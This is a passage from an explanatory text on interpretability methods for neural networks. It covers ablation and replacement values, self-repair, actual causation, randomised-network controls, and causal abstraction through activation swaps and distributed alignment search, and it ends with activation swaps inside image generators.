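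To map the network, Bleher silenced individual neurons on 128 inputs from each quadrant and recorded a link from the silenced neuron to every other neuron whose activation changed by more than a small margin. Bleher then tested groups of neurons in the same way. For the upper right quadrant, the first links to appear joined n₅ to n₁ and n₄, as the design requires, and the maps for the other quadrants were the same after relabelling. Bleher also compared the maps of this network and a second hand-built one with the results of four established methods for finding important connections. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the established method kept every link that both it and Bleher's method could represent.

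The maps did not show that n₅ works like an AND gate, since a point is in the upper right only if both coordinates are positive. The procedure tests two neurons as a group only if it has already found a link between them. n₁ and n₄ respond to different coordinates, so silencing one leaves the other unchanged. The procedure therefore never tests them together, and the AND gate appears as two separate links.

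### Does moving the input still remove the part?

Changing the input to silence a neuron does not show what would happen if that neuron were removed. Of the ten links in each map, only four follow a connection in the network. Two join neurons in the same layer, and four run backwards, for instance from n₅ to n₁. The network has no connection through which n₅ could affect n₁, but the link appears because any input change that silences n₅ also lowers n₁.

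In the gas grill example, this is like concluding that if the flame had been low, someone must have turned down the knob. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual. It may be true, but it doesn't describe the effect of the flame. The procedure also violates one of Woodward's conditions, because the change in the input affects n₈ by routes that bypass n₅. The answer "lower right" therefore can't be attributed to the loss of n₅.

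The procedure does show which neurons tend to rise and fall together as the input changes, which was close to Bleher's aim of finding neurons that jointly represent a feature. But because it changes the input gradually, it can also get stuck. In the second hand-built network, one neuron equals 2 minus another on certain inputs, so any small change that lowers one raises the other, and the procedure leaves the input where it is. More distant inputs, such as (−3, −3), silence both neurons, but the procedure never reaches them.

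### Choosing a replacement value

Even with the input fixed, an analyst can choose what replaces the removed component. Zero is the simplest choice, but there is no general reason for zero to mean "nothing". *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons that become more active when something is absent from a picture. A classifier can identify an Irish setter partly by the lack of another breed's snout. If a neuron is active because that snout is absent, setting the neuron to zero has the same effect on later layers as adding the snout to the picture.

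Replacing activations with their averages can put neurons in a state that no input produces. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations lie evenly around a circle, so their average is the centre of the circle. An activation taken from another input is one the component does produce, but it may conflict with everything else in the network.

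Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that removing a component can cause. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. An analyst measuring how much a component matters wants to capture only the effect of deletion.

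Their solution is to replace the component with the constant a* that does the least harm on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact network's output on a random input X, M(X, a) is the output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less harm than the best constant, a*. The harm from a random replacement is the average of the harms from its possible values, and this average cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Since a* also contains no information about the particular input, Li and Janson attribute any harm beyond that of a* to spoofing.

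They compared the options on GPT-2 Small, a language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". They removed each attention head and each block that processes one position at a time. As a reference, they used the activation from a matched sentence with different names, which keeps most of the input the same.

| Replacement | Effect of the best constant as a share of this replacement's effect (median component) | Rank correlation with the matched-sentence results |
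|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random sentence | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Value from a matched sentence | 88.9% | 1 |

For half the components, zeroing did at least nine times as much harm as substituting the best constant. The choice also changes how the components rank in importance, as the correlation of 0.590 shows. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that more components had to be kept to maintain performance when the unwanted parts of a model were zeroed than when they were replaced with averages. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats zero as arbitrary and repeats its main experiments with averages as a check.

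The best constant can also hide part of what a component does, because it can supply whatever the component contributes equally on every input. In the first worked example, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) and y = 2h₁ − h₂. If we test that network only on (3, 1) and (2, 2), h₁ is 2 on both inputs, so the average and the best constant are also 2, and replacing h₁ with either changes nothing. Setting h₁ to zero instead turns both answers from "yes" to "no". Using the constant shows that the network needs no information from h₁ to tell these inputs apart, while zeroing shows that it needs h₁ to contribute something. Both results are correct, and a report of either should name the replacement value and the set of inputs.

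### Redundant parts

Removing a component can fail to reveal that it is a cause, even when the replacement value is perfect. Suppose that y = max(h₁, h₂) and that h₁ and h₂ are both 1. Removing either one alone leaves y at 1, but removing both lowers y to 0. An analyst who removes only one component at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller illustrates it with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. Such coincidences are rare in everyday life, but Mueller expects redundancy to be common in networks, partly because researchers can often remove many components with little loss of performance. Testing every combination of components is impossible in a large network. Random group removals, like those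 that Shah and colleagues used on filters, help only when a run removes both redundant components. If each run removes 5 per cent of the components, that happens about once in 400 runs.

As one remedy, Mueller proposes adding activity as well as removing it. On an input where h₁ and h₂ are both 0, setting h₁ to 1 raises y to 1 and reveals the connection that the removals missed. This shows that h₁ can produce the effect, but not that it did so on the original input.

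It is uncertain how often exact overdetermination occurs. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, where the effects of components that support the same output usually add together. If y were h₁ + h₂, removing either component would visibly change the output. A related case, preemption, is better documented. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw broke the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, his would have. In a network, preemption occurs when one component produces the output and another would take over only if the first were missing.

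### Language models that compensate for a removal

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured such compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and removed one layer at a time by inserting its activation from other prompts. For each removal they calculated two effects on the score of the word that the model favoured:

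- The direct effect is the change in the score when every other layer keeps its original output.
- The total effect is the change when later layers respond to the removal.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution to the favoured word's score, even though a removal might also disrupt later layers. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more to that word, and some late layers that normally lower its score lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the loss, so removing a middle layer that directly added 2 points would lower the score by only about 0.6.

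Earlier researchers had suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks with backups. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it. They conjectured that training might occasionally break components even without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate when a single attention head is removed, across ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, and the model did better without the head.

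Some of this compensation comes from the way a language model scales its outputs rather than from backup components. Before it calculates its final scores, the model divides the sum of its components' outputs by a measure of the sum's size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and become larger. Suppose that a head contributes 0.5 to a score of 15, and that removing it raises the remaining contributions by 2 per cent. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30 per cent of the self-repair. The size of the effect depends on the value that replaces the head's output. Setting one head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct word's score, even though the head had been supporting that word and no later layer could compensate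 for its removal.

In GPT-2 Small, some of the compensation comes from heads that normally hold back copied words. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied the removal of three heads that copy the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. It found that two later heads that hold back copied words accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation. Other heads compensated by a different mechanism.

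### Effects that do not carry along a chain

Mueller also warns that in a chain of causes, A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. In a well-known example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

The same thing happens in a small system of equations. Suppose b = a and y = 1 − a + b. When a is 1, b and y are both 1. Setting b to 0 while a stays at 1 lowers y to 0, so y depends on b, and b depends on a. But setting a to 0 leaves y at 1, because b also becomes 0 and the two effects of a on y cancel out.

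Mueller gives conditions that guarantee that A affects C when A affects B and B affects C. It is sufficient, for example, that every path from A to C passes through B and that A can produce every value of B. Single neurons rarely meet these conditions because each layer has many parallel paths. An analyst who keeps only components with a clear effect on the output may therefore discard the causes of an important intermediate step.

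Something similar happened with Pythia-70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. An earlier analysis had found an internal feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but had found nothing that caused the feature. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation, instead of the model's output, as the effect to explain. This revealed a chain from detectors for particular numbers, through detectors for lists of numbers and then for increasing lists, to the feature. The search also found features that respond to citations in brackets, which probably reflected the sample of text more than the way the model counts. Mueller assigned these meanings by hand, and the example covers only one behaviour in one small model. It does show a drawback of the remedy, since keeping every local cause would soon make the map too large to understand.

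### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation to deal with cases like the two rocks. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use Halpern's revised version. A set of variables X, with the values it actually had, caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X had those values and the outcome occurred.
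2. Changing X would have prevented the outcome, possibly while some other variables stay fixed at their actual values. The fixed variables are called the contingency.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The contingency solves the problem of backups. Suppose h₁ = 1, its backup is h₂ = 1 − h₁, and y = h₁ + h₂. If h₁ becomes 0, h₂ rises to 1 and y stays at 1. But if we hold h₂ at its actual value of 0, changing h₁ to 0 lowers y to 0, so h₁ was a cause of y being 1. The direct effect in the study by McGrath and colleagues likewise holds the other layers at their original outputs. They suggested that actual causation might settle whether the removed layer or the parts that compensate for it are responsible.

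With y = max(h₁, h₂) and both at 1, holding h₂ at its actual value doesn't help, since y stays at 1. The revised definition therefore makes the pair the cause, and each component is only part of it. The older version, which Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, simplify for pictures, also allows contingencies that change other variables. We may first set h₂ to 0, which leaves y at 1, and then observe that y depends on h₁. On this version h₁ is a cause by itself, with a degree of responsibility of

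1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change first. Here k is 1, so h₁ and h₂ each have a responsibility of ½. A component whose removal changes the output with no other changes has a responsibility of 1.

Applying the definitions requires a search through combinations, because for each candidate cause, every other variable can either be part of the contingency or follow its equation. With 28 variables, there are about 2.3 × 10¹³ pairs of causes and contingencies. Strobel and colleagues' algorithm checks contingencies in groups. For each group, it calculates limits within which the network's output must lie. If no output within those limits would change the decision, it discards the group. If every output would change it, the algorithm has found a cause. Otherwise it splits the group in two and repeats the test.

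The method found every minimal cause for models with up to 28 variables, with a limit of three minutes per case. In 68.7 per cent of the cases, an explanation that gave only one minimal cause would have left out others. Strobel and colleagues also applied the method to eligibility for a US food assistance programme. When they ignored how the facts about an applicant affect one another, the median number of reported causes more than doubled, and 14.9 per cent of the causes were spurious according to their model.

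All these variables were yes-or-no facts about the input, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income. The definition could also be applied to neurons, but there would be too many pairs to check. A layer of 256 filters that are either on or off would already give about 10¹²² pairs. For internal components, actual causation is currently more useful for choosing which removals to try than for finding every cause.

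### Explanations of untrained networks

Bleher's study included a further check. Besides the hand-built networks, it covered trained networks of the same shapes and untrained ones with random weights. The untrained networks named the right quadrant about a quarter of the time, as guessing would. Bleher then mapped all of them on the same inputs and counted the neurons, links and larger groups in each map. These are the results for networks with four neurons in the first layer:

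| Quadrant | Trained network | Three untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Upper right | 24 | 48, 100, 10 |
| Upper left | 220 | 370, 419, 8 |
| Lower left | 132 | 62, 38, 20 |
| Lower right | 38 | 10, 27, 58 |

Five of the twelve untrained maps were larger than the trained network's map for the same quadrant. With three neurons in the first layer, all twelve were smaller, though one reached 327, compared with 346 for the trained network's map. Bleher concluded that the size of a map does not show that a network learned its structure. The hand-built networks could not have revealed this problem, because their designer already knew which links to expect.

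*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for many kinds of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Researchers have likewise obtained plausible heat maps, features and even causal explanations from neural networks with random weights.

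The proposed test treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. The analyst chooses a measure T of how well the explanation fits, applies the whole method to B randomised networks as well as to the real one, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p means that randomised networks rarely do as well as the trained one. One experiment trained simple classifiers to tell whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, a language model. The classifiers did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained BERT from 100 randomised versions at any layer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only at the middle layers.

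If T is the size of Bleher's maps, p is 0.75 for the upper left quadrant and 0.25 for the lower left, where the trained network's map was the largest. With only three untrained networks, p cannot fall below 0.25, so this comparison could not have established a difference. With twenty, p could be as low as 0.048.

A failed test counts against the claim that training produced the structure, or that the structure accounts for the network's skill. The removal experiment may still have measured real effects, because neurons affect one another even in an untrained network. For other claims, an analyst can compare against a different network, such as one with a single block of layers randomised or one that is partly trained.

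Randomised networks do not solve the problem of redundancy, where several explanations fit the same trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which forms of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. The best explanation e is then the one with the smallest average error:

L(e) = E[D(q, Sₑ(q))]

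where q is the network's true answer to a randomly chosen question, Sₑ(q) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and D is the difference between them. If several explanations tie for the smallest error, the researcher should report all of them.

For example, suppose y is the maximum of h₁ and h₂, and both are 1. We ask what y would be with neither removed, with h₁ removed, with h₂ removed and with both removed, and we allow only explanations with one component. "y = h₁" gets three of the four answers right, and so does "y = h₂". They are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them, and the remaining error suggests that the allowed explanations are too narrow. If we allow two components, "y is the larger of h₁ and h₂" gets all four right, but so does "y is h₁ + h₂, up to a limit of 1". No further removal can distinguish these two explanations, but setting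 h₁ to 2 can, because the network then outputs 2 and the second explanation predicts 1.

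## Testing a proposed description of a network by swapping activations

A formula such as "y is the larger of h₁ and h₂" is a small functional causal model. For a realistic network, an analyst would like an equally short description in terms of meaningful quantities, such as "the sum of the first two numbers", even if thousands of neurons compute them. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a description is correct. The analyst proposes a simple causal model, or algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and makes corresponding interventions in both. If the outputs agree under every intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that matching.

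### An example with addition

An introduction to the method from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that correctly adds three numbers and has three internal neurons, L₁, L₂ and L₃. The proposed algorithm is:

- S₁ = x₁ + x₂
- w = x₃
- S₂ = S₁ + w

The analyst suspects that L₃ plays the part of S₁ and tests this with two inputs:

1. Run the algorithm on [1, 3, 5]. S₁ is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. S₁ is 9 and the output is 15.
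3. Run it on [1, 3, 5] again, but set S₁ to 9, its value in the second run. The output is 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the same activation swap in the network by running it on [1, 3, 5] while L₃ keeps the activation it had on [4, 5, 6].

If the network also outputs 14, which is not the correct sum for either input, that is evidence that L₃ carries the sum of the first two numbers. Checking ordinary sums could not provide this evidence, because a network that adds the last two numbers first gets the same totals. The swap would give 1 + 11 = 12 if L₃ carried x₂ + x₃, and 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 if it carried x₁ alone, so the analyst needs many pairs of inputs to tell the possibilities apart.

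Removing L₃ would not distinguish between these three hypotheses. They all imply that the network uses L₃, so a changed output would fit any of them. An analyst can remove a component without knowing what it does, but swapping its activations tests a hypothesis about what it represents. The hypothesis predicts a particular output for every pair of inputs, which the analyst can compare with the network's actual output.

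Few descriptions fit a network perfectly, so researchers report the interchange accuracy:

interchange accuracy = swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output / swaps tried

With n inputs, there are n² ways to choose one input to run and one to take a value from. Swapping k variables at once, each from a separately chosen input, gives nᵏ⁺¹ combinations, so experimenters usually test a sample. An interchange accuracy of 1 over all combinations means the description holds for those inputs. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing would score about 0.5. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still have a low interchange accuracy if it solves the task in some other way.

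### Looking for a direction instead of a neuron

A network may spread one quantity over many neurons and use each neuron for several quantities. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example in which swapping single neurons fails for this reason. The network computes "p and q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

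- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- o = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The answer is "true" if o is positive, which happens only on the input (1, 1), where o is 0.08. Suppose the analyst matches p to h₁ and q to h₂, runs the network on (0, 1) and replaces p with its value from (1, 1). The algorithm then computes "true and true", which is true. In the network, the same swap changes h₁ to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94, so o is −0.26 and the answer is "false". The matching therefore fails, although the network is right on all four inputs.

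The weights rotate the point (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees, which mixes the two inputs. Rotating the activations back separates them again:

- d₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁
- d₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

d₁ and d₂ are directions in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron. If the analyst swaps d₁ instead of h₁ and then rotates the result back into the original form, h₁ is 0.60, h₂ is 1.28 and o is 0.08. The network's answer is now "true", as the algorithm predicts.

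Nobody knows the right rotation for a large network in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds one by trial and correction:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many directions to assign to each variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the network on two or more inputs and rotate the layer's activations.
3. Swap the values along the chosen directions, rotate back and let the network finish its calculation.
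4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output under the same swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the difference.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat many thousands of times. The search changes only the matching and leaves the network's weights fixed. Directions that belong to no variable keep their original values, so the method allows for activity that the algorithm does not describe. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later automated part of the first step by learning how many directions to assign to each variable, and applied the method to the language model Alpaca.

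### Are both pairs the same?

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues used a task that psychologists have given to people and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) should give "yes", and (A, B, C, C) should give "no". Each object was a random list of numbers. A feed-forward network with three layers learned the task from 1.92 million examples and answered correctly every time, including on objects it had not seen in training.

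They compared three algorithms that all solve the task. The first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The second has a variable only for whether the first pair matches, and leaves the rest to the final step. The third merely stores the first object. These are the interchange accuracies for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight directions per variable:

| Variables in the proposed algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
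|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The first algorithm fits the first layer perfectly. Without rotation, the best group of neighbouring neurons Geiger and colleagues found scored 0.60. Replacing the learned rotation with the closest assignment of whole neurons gave a score of 0.73.

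The second algorithm is not really an alternative, because any network that checks both pairs also checks the first. The rotation that worked for both pairs should have worked for the first pair alone, so the lower score of 0.90 probably means the search missed a better rotation. A low interchange accuracy can therefore result from a poor search as well as a wrong hypothesis. The scores in the table are also the best of three searches, measured on the same swaps used to guide the searches.

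A part of a network may get a perfect score without representing what the description says it does. For example, the eight directions for "the first pair matches" might just store the two objects, which later layers then compare. Geiger and colleagues tested this by looking within those directions for a smaller set that represented the first object. The best score was only 0.51, so the network seems to represent the relation itself.

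The same check gave a different result for a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car, because a taxi is a kind of car. An algorithm with a variable for whether one word implies the other reached an interchange accuracy of 1.00 in the ninth layer. But the directions for that variable could be split into smaller sets that carried the identities of the two words, with scores of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words separately, which the interchange accuracy alone could not show.

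### Replacing and transforming equations

Distributed alignment search overwrites part of a layer's activation and lets the rest respond to the input as usual. It is therefore a soft intervention, and its effect depends on the equation it modifies. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to all such interventions in the 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction*. Earlier theory covered replacing a whole equation with a constant or a new function. The journal version adds transformations, which are rules that turn any existing equation into a new one.

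The component h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) from the first worked example shows the difference:

| Intervention | New equation for h₁ |
|---|---|
| Replace with a constant | 1 |
| Replace with a new function | max(0, x₁ − 2) |
| Transform by adding 1 | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + 1 |

The analyst can apply "add 1" without knowing the old equation. Activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, is an intervention of this kind.

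Geiger and colleagues use the wider definition to bring many methods under one theory, including activation swaps, steering and attempts to erase a concept from a network. They also define when a description is approximately faithful and when one neuron has several roles. The methods differ partly in how many variables the proposed algorithm has. According to the Stanford AI Lab, a method that only changes inputs and observes outputs tests an algorithm with two variables. Measuring how much of an input's effect passes through one component tests a chain of three variables.

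### What if the matching can be arbitrarily complex?

A rotation is a simple kind of matching, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require simplicity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what follows if the matching can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, given five assumptions:

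1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as all texts and all digital images do.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some set of activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
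5. The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

The addition example shows how the proof works if its network meets the assumptions. A layer's activations identify the input, so the matching can translate them into a code in which each entry identifies the input on its own. Swapping one entry creates a mixed code, in which that entry stands for [4, 5, 6] and the others for [1, 3, 5]. No ordinary run produces such a code, so the designer of the matching can choose which activations it translates back into. The designer can pick activations that make the network output 14, to support the algorithm that adds the first two numbers first, or 12, to support the one that adds the last two first.

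The matching is in effect a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answer to every swap. The network only has to turn the chosen activations into an output, and it would do this equally well for either algorithm, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network adds.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random initial weights almost always satisfy the second assumption, assuming unlimited numerical precision. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two that produced the same activations. The third assumption can fail for some language models because their final layer may be unable to give certain words the highest probability.

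Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as matchings, to test whether a matching that has been proved to exist can also be found. They repeated the experiment with pairs of objects and measured the results on new swaps. The score again fell sharply by the third layer with rotations, but it was almost perfect in every layer with complex matchings, so the earlier evidence that the algorithm fits only the first layer disappeared. The most complex matching scored over 80 per cent even in an untrained network, which could not do the task at all.

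The algorithm that stores the first object still scored about 50 per cent on the trained network, although the theorem implies that a perfect matching exists for it too. The matching was probably too small to learn such a complicated table. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on 1,000 swaps, it got more than 99 per cent of them right, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55 per cent.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, where the next word should be the receiver's name. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Complex matchings reached 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models did not learn the task even with full training. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training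 steps, but for that model the most complex matching scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. These results go beyond the theorem, whose fifth assumption excludes networks that cannot do the task.

Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma for the analyst. Simple matchings may miss information that the network stores in a complicated way, while complex ones may perform the algorithm's computation themselves. The theory of causal abstraction does not specify how complex a matching should be.

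### Restricting the matching

The most common reply is to allow only rotations or similarly simple matchings. A rotation applies the same rule to every input, so it cannot contain a separate entry for every swap.

Additional experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this reply, because they used networks whose algorithm was known. The task involved three pairs of objects. If a, b and c stand for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches", two algorithms give the same answers:

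- (a and b) or (b and c)
- b and (a or c)

The researchers trained one network to hold the two results in brackets from the first algorithm in its second layer, by swapping activations during training and rewarding the outputs that the algorithm predicted. With rotations, the first algorithm scored perfectly at that layer and the second scored about 0.75. In a network trained on the second algorithm, the second scored perfectly and the first scored about 0.65. Rotations therefore identified the right algorithm in both networks. Complex matchings removed almost all of the difference between the scores, so they could not identify it.

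The score for rotations also rose roughly as the largest Pythia model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively convincing but could not give an argument for it. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Geiger and colleagues had seen a related problem in untrained networks. Rotations could not raise the score above chance in small networks, but could when the layers had far more neurons than the 16 numbers in the input, because a larger random network offers more directions to search.

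There is also evidence that some networks, such as recurrent networks that memorise sequences, store information in ways that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend rotations only when an analyst has reason to expect the network to store the relevant information linearly.

### Testing the matching on new inputs

A lookup table should fail on inputs that are not in it. The first Pythia tests used new sentences, but names from training could reappear in them. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely new names, even complex matchings failed on the untrained model, so its earlier perfect result had apparently depended on familiar names. On the trained model, a complex matching still scored perfectly and a rotation scored reasonably well.

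Testing on new inputs does not always reveal when the matching, rather than the network, computes the answer. In the task with pairs of objects, the test objects were new random lists of numbers, yet the complex matching still scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network. Checking whether two lists are equal is simple enough for a matching to learn in a way that carries over to new lists. Researchers therefore still need to run the same search on an untrained network, the control that also exposed misleading heat maps and classifiers.

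The choice of new inputs also matters. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example of a model with two inputs that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1. A simpler model describes it perfectly on those inputs, but on the input (1, 0) the simpler model predicts an output of 0 when the real output is 1. More tests on equal inputs would not have revealed this error.

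### How certain is the score?

Even with a suitable matching and suitable inputs, interchange accuracy is estimated from a sample. Researchers often watch the score as results come in, and those who stop when it looks good tend to overstate the accuracy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) offers guarantees that account for this.

The analyst first states which inputs and which swaps the score should cover. If the number of swaps n is fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sample's score differs from the true score by no more than

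√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05, and estimating the score to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 swaps. To allow a check after every swap, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth check. These chances of error add up to δ over infinitely many checks, so the analyst can stop at any time.

A second method usually needs far fewer swaps. As results arrive, it places imaginary bets against each possible value of the true score, using that value to set the odds. If the value is correct, the chance that the bettor's money ever grows 20-fold is at most 5 per cent, so the method rules out a value once bets against it have grown that much. Analysts can also favour swaps that seem likely to fail, provided that they weight the results to correct for the uneven selection.

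Asiaee tried the methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The proposed descriptions were smaller networks that kept some of the 512 neurons in the original's second layer. One kept the 256 neurons whose activations varied most. When each of these had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the smaller network agreed with the original 99.0 per cent of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify that the true rate of agreement was at least 90 per cent, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method. When the chance of a swap rose to 50 per cent, agreement fell to 68.9 per cent, and none of the 12 smaller networks in the comparison reached 90 per cent. An interchange accuracy therefore means little unless the analyst also reports how they chose the swaps.

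Asiaee states that these guarantees concern the estimate, not whether the description captures the network's causal structure. The complex matchings that scored 100 per cent on untrained Pythia models could also be certified, as long as the stated inputs used the familiar names.

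## Exchanging parts inside image generators

Activation swaps are also useful when there is no proposed algorithm to test. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) used them to find out which components work together in generators of face, animal and object images. If a group of components controls only hair, replacing its activations for one face with those from another should change the hair and leave the rest of the face the same.

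### The generator as a causal model

Besserve and colleagues call their version of a functional causal model a causal generative model. Its latent variables z are exogenous and independent of one another. They determine the internal variables V, which determine the output picture Y. The internal variables are usually the channels of one hidden layer, where a channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces. The theory also assumes that no two settings of the latent variables give the same picture.

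To obtain a unit-level counterfactual, the analyst replaces the equations for a group of channels E and reruns the generator on the same z. The unit is z, which serves as the noise that a counterfactual must hold fixed. The analyst knows z for an image the generator has just made but must infer it for a photograph from elsewhere. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) include an encoder that estimates z. Many generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, have no encoder.

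A counterfactual is faithful if the original generator could have produced its output from some setting of the latent variables. An unfaithful counterfactual may contain visible errors, for instance because a very large activation overwhelms the later layers. It may also show something new and sensible, such as an animal in a place where it never appears in the training images.

### Why a modular group can change independently

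Earlier researchers had looked for generators in which each latent variable controls one property of the picture, which Besserve and colleagues call extrinsic disentanglement. The latent variables are statistically independent, so the properties they control would have to be independent too. Many real properties, such as skin colour and hair colour, are not independent. Intrinsic disentanglement requires only that a change in the picture correspond to a change in one group of internal variables. Besserve and colleagues proved that a counterfactual is faithful exactly when it is intrinsically disentangled.

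They call a group of channels modular if every state the group can take is compatible with every state the rest of the layer can take. Some combinations may be rare, but none may be impossible. Suppose a layer has three channels, v₁ = z₁, v₂ = 2z₁ and v₃ = z₂, and both latent variables lie between 0 and 1:

| Picture | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | Latent variables that give this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | (0.2, 0.9) |
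| Second | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.1) |
| First, with v₁ and v₂ from the second | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | (0.5, 0.9) |
| First, with only v₁ from the second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | None |

Together v₁ and v₂ form a modular group, so exchanging both gives a state that the generator could have reached without an exchange. Exchanging v₁ alone breaks the rule that v₂ is twice v₁. The picture may still be faithful, because the definition concerns only the output. If the later layers used only the sum v₁ + v₂, the last row would give the same picture as the latent variables (0.3, 0.9).

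The result is guaranteed to be faithful if the group shares no latent variables with the rest of the layer and the inserted values are ones the group can take. Real generators seldom meet this condition because their first layer usually connects every latent variable to every channel, so experiments are needed to determine whether a trained generator contains modular groups.

### Making hybrids and mapping their effects

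The procedure for a chosen group E is:

1. Draw two lists of latent variables, z₁ and z₂, and generate a picture from each.
2. Run the generator on z₁ again, but give the channels in E the activations they had on z₂.
3. Let the later layers finish the calculation. The result is a hybrid.
4. Subtract the first picture from the hybrid at every pixel and drop the minus signs.
5. Repeat with many random pairs and average the results.

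The average is the group's influence map:

IM(E) = E[ |Y(z₁, with E from z₂) − Y(z₁)| ]

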